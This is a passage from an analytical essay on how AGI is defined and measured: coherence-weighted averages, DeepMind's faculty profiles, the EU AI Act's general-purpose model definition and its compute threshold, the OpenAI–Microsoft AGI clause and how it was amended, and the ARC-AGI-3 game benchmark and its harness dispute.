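A system that scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory would average 81%, which sounds close to general, even though it would retain nothing from the previous day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the objection into the score. An ordinary average assumes what he calls compensability, meaning that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. He replaces it with a family of averages in which a single number, p, controls how far this is allowed:

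M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The scores in the n domains are s₁ to sₙ. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more. The case p = 0 is defined separately as the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. The table shows four of these means for a system that scores 90% in nine domains and poorly in the tenth.

| Average | What it assumes | Tenth at 10% | Tenth at 1% | Tenth at 0% |
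|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | A point gained in any domain is worth the same | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | Doubling any score is worth the same | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | The weakest scores dominate | 50 | 9 | 0 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | Strengths never make up for a gap | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Fourati averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. GPT-5's score is more than three times GPT-4's but far below its own arithmetic mean.

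He defends strictness by arguing that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability can limit everything else. He also points out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so extreme gaps are unusual in human intelligence.

The direction of the correction seems right, but the results are very sensitive to scores at or near zero. In the table, the geometric mean falls by 15 points when the tenth score drops from 10% to 1%, and by another 57 when it drops from 1% to 0%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Without this floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16. With a floor a million times smaller, it would be 4, with no change in GPT-5's abilities.

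The result also depends on how finely someone divides the list of abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning in the original test. When Fourati takes a geometric mean of the five abilities within that domain, the score drops to 19% with the original weights and 5% without them, because GPT-5 scored zero on card sorting. Auditory processing drops from 60% to almost nothing because GPT-5 scored zero on rhyme, rhythm and musical judgement. Almost any person would also score zero on some ability if an examiner divided the list finely enough.

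Deafness is a counterexample to treating every gap as a bottleneck. A deaf adult would score close to zero on auditory processing and so, on a geometric mean, close to zero overall, even though deafness is not a lack of general intelligence. Whether a gap matters depends on which other abilities need the missing one, which makes memory a much better candidate for a bottleneck than hearing. A single value of p applied to every domain can't represent that difference.

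Fourati supports his 24% score for GPT-5 by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%. The 24% is closer to those results than the 58% he gets using an arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a common scale. Scores also depend heavily on which tests are included. In his second example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% over 17 ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests memory across sessions. Fourati cautions that no total can measure progress towards AGI if essential abilities are missing from the list.

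### Comparing systems with people

DeepMind's 2023 levels rate a system by how it compares with skilled adults across most tasks, rather than by adding up domains. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes the level below these, "Emerging", as roughly equal to an unskilled person. The levels are easy to understand, but they don't come with a list of tasks, so two people can agree on the definition and still place the same system at different levels.

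The framework DeepMind researchers published in March 2026 is closer to a test. It names ten faculties, eight of which are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of those eight. Unlike the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, the list doesn't include general knowledge, mathematics or speed as separate faculties, though the framework measures speed separately.

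Evaluators would give a system many private tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then plot a profile showing where the system falls among those adults in each faculty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* illustrates these profiles only with hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show how close any real system is to AGI.

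This is a better human baseline than an exam pass mark, but the profiles are easy to misread. The paper describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. Such a system would beat half the people in each faculty, but not necessarily the same half. With two unrelated faculties, only a quarter of people fall below both medians. With ten faculties, bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair (a figure made up for illustration), only about one person in eleven would fall below all ten medians, and the same share would exceed them all. Being above the median at everything is a much higher standard than being a typical adult.

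Giving people and machines the same instructions makes the comparison fair, but the popular claim is about how much instruction a system needs, and testing that would require varying the instructions. Evaluators would also need better tests than those that exist now. When DeepMind announced the framework, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in existing evaluation, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Several of these matter most when a request is vague, because the system then has to notice what it doesn't know, plan without being given the steps, and work out what the other person probably wants.

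In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel separate the range of problems an agent can solve from its ability to work without detailed instructions. They grade agents separately on autonomy, power to affect the world, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality. Generality has five degrees above zero: one task, a family of related tasks, several different domains, most human cognitive domains, and all of them. The ability to interpret underspecified objectives is part of the top grade for goal complexity and isn't on the generality scale.

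Their examples from 2025 show that a system can get different grades on the two scales. A Waymo driverless car gets a 2 for generality, because it only drives, but a 4 for goal complexity, because it has to balance safety, speed, comfort and traffic law. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets no higher a grade for generality than ChatGPT-3.5, but it gets a 4 for goal complexity because it can carry out longer sequences of actions. They also grade AlphaGo. None of the four systems reaches the top of either scale.

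The grades are the researchers' judgements, without pass marks or human baselines, so they are better for describing a system than for measuring it. The top grade for goal complexity also combines two different abilities, interpreting vague objectives and generating new goals without limit. Most people who want an assistant to interpret vague objectives would be alarmed if it also generated new goals without limit.

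### Whether AGI is already here

When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, their case rested on models doing a wide range of tasks modestly well, even with errors. On DeepMind's scale, language models with that profile count as "Emerging AGI". So the two sides could largely agree about what the models of the time could do and still disagree about whether "Emerging AGI" should be called AGI.

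Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a similar case in *Nature* in February 2026. They compare AI with individual people, none of whom can do everything, and argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or humanlike thinking. This is a fair reply to critics who treat any mistake as proof that a system isn't general. It leaves open how much breadth is enough, and a critic who thinks learning on the job is essential can accept the comparison and still conclude that AI isn't general.

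GPT-5 did not qualify as AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, most clearly because of its memory. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could answer that people with severe amnesia still reason and hold conversations, and that we don't say they lack general intelligence. That is an argument against automatically disqualifying a system for a single score of zero. It is weaker support for the claim that a machine can take on any problem, since a person who can't retain yesterday's instructions needs a lot of help to do most jobs.

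Joscha Bach's complaint that language models have to absorb the whole internet first is about how a system acquires its abilities. None of these scores measure that, so higher scores can't resolve his complaint. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the same mark to a model that learned calculus from ten textbooks and one that needed ten million documents, and DeepMind's framework deliberately assesses what a system accomplishes, not how. A defender of the models can reply that evolution and years of schooling also prepare people, but that only makes the comparison harder. Testing Bach's standard would require an experiment in which a system and a person start on something unfamiliar to both and evaluators measure how much experience each needs.

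Even that experiment would not answer Ben Goertzel's objection, because he wants to see a creative spark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves creativity out of its ten faculties, partly because judgements of quality are so subjective, especially when the work is entirely new. A system could therefore pass every test described here without convincing him, and he would have no agreed score to support his view.

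## Definitions with legal effect in the EU AI Act and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that supply "general-purpose" models, and the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft ended some of Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reached AGI. Both therefore needed a definition, although researchers disagree about what counts as general. The EU based its definition on breadth, and the two companies based theirs on autonomy and paid work. Neither was easy to check, so the EU later added a figure for computing operations, and the companies reportedly added one for dollars of profit.

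### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the definition in Article 3(63) of the Act. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other developers. The definition applies however the company releases the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

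A company that supplies such a model must document it for the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Suppliers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk", have further duties, such as testing the models and reporting incidents. According to the guidelines, the Commission can enforce these rules with fines from 2 August 2026.

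Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what it can do. Under Recital 98, a model counts as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example because they can produce many kinds of content.

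Article 3(63) doesn't compare the model with people. Its only standard of performance is "competently", so a model's breadth under the Act depends on a threshold that nobody has stated. The article doesn't mention autonomy either. That omission seems deliberate, since the Act's definition of an "AI system", reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, covers machines designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". A model that waits for a user's instruction at every step can still be general-purpose, provided it can follow many kinds of instructions.

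So when a company correctly calls its model "general-purpose" in the EU's sense, this implies that the model can perform a wide range of tasks, but not that it can solve any problem, match human ability or work out what to do without detailed instructions.

### Training compute as an indicator

Companies need something more definite than "significant generality" to know whether the law applies to their models, so the European Commission chose an indicator. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission decided that it could not write a precise list of tasks because general-purpose models and their uses vary too much.

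The Commission justifies the second condition by arguing that a model trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission also includes image and video generators because they can produce very varied pictures, though it accepts that they usually perform a narrower range of tasks.

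For many language models, a developer can estimate the operations with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model trains on. The 6 is there because a model uses each parameter in about two operations when it makes a prediction and in about four more when it corrects itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

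6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^23

That is just over the threshold. With 2 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 0.96 × 10^23, just under it, though hardly any user would notice the difference. The Commission also allows an error of up to 30% of a company's estimate, so in either case the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold.

The indicator and the recital can also give different results for the same model. To justify the threshold, the Commission calculated the training compute of several existing models. One had 3.8 billion parameters, well above the recital's one billion, but training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took 0.75 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which is below the indicator's threshold. Another had 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold.

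The Commission doesn't treat the indicator as final. A model above the line is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one below the line is general-purpose if it turns out to be broad. The guidelines give several examples of narrow models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

- a model that only transcribes speech produces text, so it meets the indicator, but it isn't general-purpose;
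- the same goes for a model that only reads text aloud, and for one that generates songs from a prompt and lyrics;
- a model that only plays chess fails the indicator as well, because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

In each case someone has to look at what the model can do, and the guidelines don't specify how many tasks make a wide range or when two tasks, such as translating from French and translating from German, are distinct. Fourati's scores for GPT-5 changed with how finely he divided its abilities, and a count of tasks would change in the same way. The guidelines' examples are easy to classify because they are extreme. They don't include a harder case like a model that writes and explains computer code but does little else.

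Compute is also questionable as a measure of generality. It measures how much arithmetic went into training a model, and the chess player shows that a developer can devote a great deal of training to one skill. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and may use benchmarks in future. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute for now because companies have to track it anyway, but asks for an alternative route based on capabilities. It rejects the amount of training data as a proxy because quality matters more than volume. That objection also applies to compute, since the formula multiplies by the volume of data and ignores its quality.

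Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, exposes another gap in the compute threshold. Under the guidelines, the small model's developer need not count the operations that trained the large one, so the small model can gain a good deal of breadth while its official compute stays low. The exception for broad models below the threshold covers this case in principle, but classification then depends on the model's breadth rather than its compute.

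The case for the indicator is practical, since a small company can multiply three numbers in a minute, whereas a credible test of breadth would be expensive and, as the previous section showed, disputed. The choice of threshold still matters a lot. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines had set it at 10^22, which would have caught the 3.8-billion-parameter model above. The Commission says it raised the figure because several of the models behind the draft came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This reason concerns whom to regulate and has little to do with how general the models were. The guidelines also do not bind anyone outside the Commission, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

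The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation. The consolidated version of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, still defines "general-purpose AI model". The compute indicator also appears to still apply, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026 and the only entry on the scope of these duties is the July 2025 document.

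### OpenAI's charter definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is more demanding than the EU's in almost every respect, since it requires systems to be autonomous and to do better than people. Measuring whether a system meets it would require deciding what each phrase means.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether to measure work by hours, pay or something else. Suppose desk work accounts for 45% of hours worked and 60% of pay (the numbers are invented). A system that outperforms people at all desk work and no physical work would then meet the threshold if we measure by pay, but not if we measure by hours. Counting occupations or separate tasks could give another answer. Unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, also has economic value, and including it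 would make the target harder to reach.

If AGI is measured by the money value of work, a system can stop qualifying without losing any ability, because its success can lower the price of what it does. Suppose human work is worth 100 billion euros a year, and a system becomes better than people at 55 billion euros' worth of it. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. If people buy the same amount as before, the system's share is now worth 5.5 billion out of 50.5 billion, or about 11%, so it no longer qualifies at current prices. Fixing the list of work and its prices at a stated date would solve this, but the charter gives no date. A fixed list would also answer Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that the list of valuable tasks keeps growing, though it would slowly go out of date.

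"Outperform humans" needs a human baseline, which could be the average worker in a job, the best one, or a team with good software. A system could also be cheaper than people but do worse work. Many jobs have no score to compare. Two employers may well disagree about which of two managers is better, and comparing a software manager with a human one would be no easier.

"Highly autonomous" is the phrase closest to the popular claim. One could measure autonomy by how long a system runs before someone has to step in, or by how many of its decisions need approval, but the charter sets no level for either. An autonomous system can also work from very detailed instructions, such as an agent that runs all night on a forty-page specification. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still depend on people to write down exactly what they want. In practice it would probably need some skill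 with vague requests, but more because of the phrase "most economically valuable work" than "autonomous", since many jobs include working out what a client means.

The plural "systems" in the charter's definition of AGI could be read to include a thousand specialised programs that together beat people at most work, although none of them is general. The 2019 contract with Microsoft rules out that reading by defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system", but otherwise follows the charter's wording closely, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

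OpenAI has not always used this definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. The charter does attach a commitment to its definition. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Applying that promise would require estimating the chance that a project will build AGI, which the charter doesn't define precisely enough to recognise.

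### The AGI clause

A vague definition of AGI is tolerable in a mission statement but awkward in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in the company. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this problem through OpenAI's publications. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The deal was not to cover AGI, which fits the charter's aim that AGI should benefit everybody.

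Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have been void. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes a possible loss of access to future models or intellectual property, and adds that OpenAI alone could trigger the clause. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the narrower loss better, but even that would have been serious because Microsoft was building products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to claim AGI early, Microsoft had one to resist the claim, and the definition left room for dispute.

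Under a later agreement, made in 2023, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Willison cites a December 2024 report of these terms by The Information, a technology news site, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors. Neither company has published the agreement's text.

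Accountants can check profits much more easily than anyone can check whether a machine outperforms humans at most work, but profit is a poor measure of generality. A program that only found oil might earn $100 billion, while a very general system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate the profits, so applying the threshold still requires some judgement.

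The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors. If AGI required systems that could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due, OpenAI could not avoid paying them by declaring AGI. Evidence from the Musk trial supports this reading. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that put Microsoft's target return at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. At that rate the target doubles in about four years. If the definition of AGI moved with the investors' entitlements, the standard would have become harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

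In October 2025, the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't name the panel's members, explain how the companies would choose them, or give the definition they would apply. The panel could stop OpenAI from claiming AGI too early, but nothing in the announcement let it act before OpenAI made a declaration.

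The same agreement made fewer terms depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Other terms still depended on AGI, including Microsoft's exclusivity and the share of revenue that OpenAI paid it. The companies described these terms slightly differently. OpenAI wrote that the revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a final date that would apply even without AGI. He told investors on an earnings call the next day that the revenue share and exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030" (transcript published by Microsoft, 2025).

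Two months before that agreement, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. A contract can still bind its parties to a term they consider useless for research, but it is hard to see how a panel could have applied this one without first settling the questions about pay, hours and human baselines that the charter leaves open.

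OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, on 27 February 2026. In a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* that day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. The statement didn't include the definition, which may have been the wording of the 2019 contract, the reported profit threshold, or a combination of the two.

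### What replaced the clause

Two months later, on 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without defining AGI. The next day, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement that changed the terms again. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a list of terms that mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Microsoft published the same list.

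| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | On any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
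| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration | Apply | Not mentioned |

The April terms no longer tie the revenue share to AGI. The announcement describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are clearly right about the payments. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2027 and the panel had agreed, the payments would have stopped under the October terms. Under the April terms, they continue until 2030 or until they reach the cap. Microsoft has also given up its exclusivity, so that no longer depends on AGI either.

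The last two rows of the table are less certain. The companies have published only a five-point summary of the amended agreement, which would not necessarily show whether they kept or removed those terms. A finding of AGI may therefore still affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods.

The change isn't evidence of whether OpenAI had reached AGI by April 2026, and it doesn't show what either company expected. Microsoft may have thought AGI was close and wanted payments that a declaration of AGI couldn't stop. OpenAI may have thought AGI was far off, in which case it lost little by giving up the right to stop them, and the cap limited what it would owe. Both companies could also have had no firm view and preferred predictable payments. In their announcement, they gave simplicity, flexibility and certainty as reasons, which fits that last explanation, though companies rarely disclose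 disagreements over definitions.

The amendment removed a large financial interest in whether AGI had been reached. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or come close, its revenue share payments to Microsoft no longer depended on others accepting that claim.

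## ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games whose players have to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", which makes the benchmark the most direct test of whether AI can act without being told how. The best AI systems scored below 1% at release. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

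The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The definition builds on Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which treats intelligence as how efficiently one acquires new skills. By that standard, someone who learns a new board game passably in an evening has an ability that a program lacks if it needs millions of practice games, even if the program ends up playing better.

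ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by the number of moves a player makes in a game it has never seen. This is close to the experiment needed to test Joscha Bach's complaint about language models, except that only experience inside the game counts. The score doesn't penalize a model for how long it thinks between moves or for its earlier training on internet data.

### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one public game, cd82, in which the player has to work out that one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner.

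The designers used only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall, one shape can be inside another, and some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions like green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The team considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together.

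Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial without words, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The tutorial is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, about once in 355 tries in the game ls20. For levels in general, the designers wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private, and the designers gave them different mechanics from the public ones. ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models over the internet, and calls this half "semi-private" because some leakage is possible. It reserves the other half for its competition.

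The slogan that the games have no stated goals is slightly exaggerated. The prompt that ARC Prize used at release begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This is followed by a request for an exact action and a note that the model's reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers got the same prompt, and that both they and the models were told which actions were available. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a model receives a text version of the new grid and the current level number after each move.

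The player knows there is something to win but has to discover what winning consists of. The game gives no rules or method, but the player can check for success because the level number goes up. The order of the levels also gives some help, because someone arranged them to teach, which is a kind of instruction even without words. By contrast, a new employee using unfamiliar office software can't count on the first screen being easy, or on the job being possible.

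### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without squaring, it would score 10%, so squaring penalizes blind trial and error more. An AI scores zero on a level it doesn't finish.

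The 1% example can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a model that finishes a level earns at least about 4% for it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect of this limit negligible, which is true for strong models, but it could matter for weak ones. A model that needed six times the human number of actions on every level would score zero with the limit and 2.8% without it, which is more than any model scored at release.

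A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that finishes only the first three levels can earn at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, however few actions it uses. The paper's examples use five levels, but real games have at least six. In a six-level game, finishing the first three would earn at most 6/21, or 29%. The overall score is the plain average across games.

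The descriptions of the cap on level scores are inconsistent. The maximum is 115% in both the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation, but the formula applies the cap before squaring, which gives a maximum of 1.15² = 1.3225, or about 132%. ARC Prize probably intended 115%, since two of the three descriptions agree on it.

The difference affects how much fast play on some levels can make up for one slow level. Suppose an AI earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, and the human baseline for the last level is 100 actions. The AI can still get 100% for the game if it takes up to 119 actions on that level with a cap of 115%, or up to 167 with a cap of 132%. With either cap, ARC Prize's statement that a score of 100% means matching the human baseline on every level isn't strictly true.

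### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for any special ability. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt per game and about 20 minutes to finish it. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

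About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level. The designers revised or dropped the games that failed this test. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore guaranteed by how the games were selected. It means that a few people out of about ten can solve any given game, and it is much weaker evidence that one person could solve them all.

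Across the 25 public games, ARC Prize's figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

The baseline for each level also comes only from players who finished it. ARC Prize ranks them by number of actions and uses the middle player's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of players is even. On a hard late level, most of the weaker players have already dropped out of the ranking. A score of 100% therefore means solid play on every level of every game, well above what a typical visitor to the test centre managed.

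This baseline is already more lenient than the original. At release, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best human and capped credit at 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. ARC Prize changed the baseline partly because some of the players' early choices were a matter of luck, so a single lucky player could set a standard that nobody else could fairly be expected to meet.

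### From 0.5% to 62.7% on the same interface

The table shows how models did on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own minimal interface, which it now calls the Standard harness.

| Model | Developer | Tested in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Spring | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By July | 7.8% |
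| Opus 5 | Anthropic | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. At launch, The Decoder reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37%. The test conditions also changed once. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a reworded prompt that explicitly invited the model to carry information forward, and said it would not retest the six earlier models because that would cost about $40,000. The early scores may therefore be a little low by comparison, though the new wording probably doesn't explain most of the rise to 62.7%.

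ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to find out why the models did so badly. Most often, a model identified what an action did but failed to work out a rule of the game from it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one keypress rotated the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target. The models also confused the games with familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game that involves combining features of a key, as the arcade game Breakout.

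Even clearing a level could mislead a model about the rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. That mistake didn't stop it from clearing the first level, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never got past it. It scored 2.04% for the game because the first of the seven levels carries only 1/28 of the weight.

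Later models were much better at forming a theory of the game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says it completed five public games that no earlier model had completed. Opus 5 ran only at "high" effort because the testing window was short, so its score of 30.2% may understate what it could do.

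ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra went further, inventing a shorthand for each game to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn, the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. ARC Prize also found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, or better. It had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more moves than a person.

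### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers looked at how the official harness handled the model's memory and found two problems.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 full grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. A single late level can take more actions than that, as in level 6 of the game vc33, where people needed about 50.

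OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's thoughts from one move to the next, and "compaction" summarises the older part of the record instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it describes the mechanism in detail, and ARC Prize's tests of Astra later found a larger effect in the same direction.

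According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also asked whether the interface was as neutral as intended, or whether ARC Prize had run Sol through an older type of connection with fewer features than Anthropic's. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the difference in connections.

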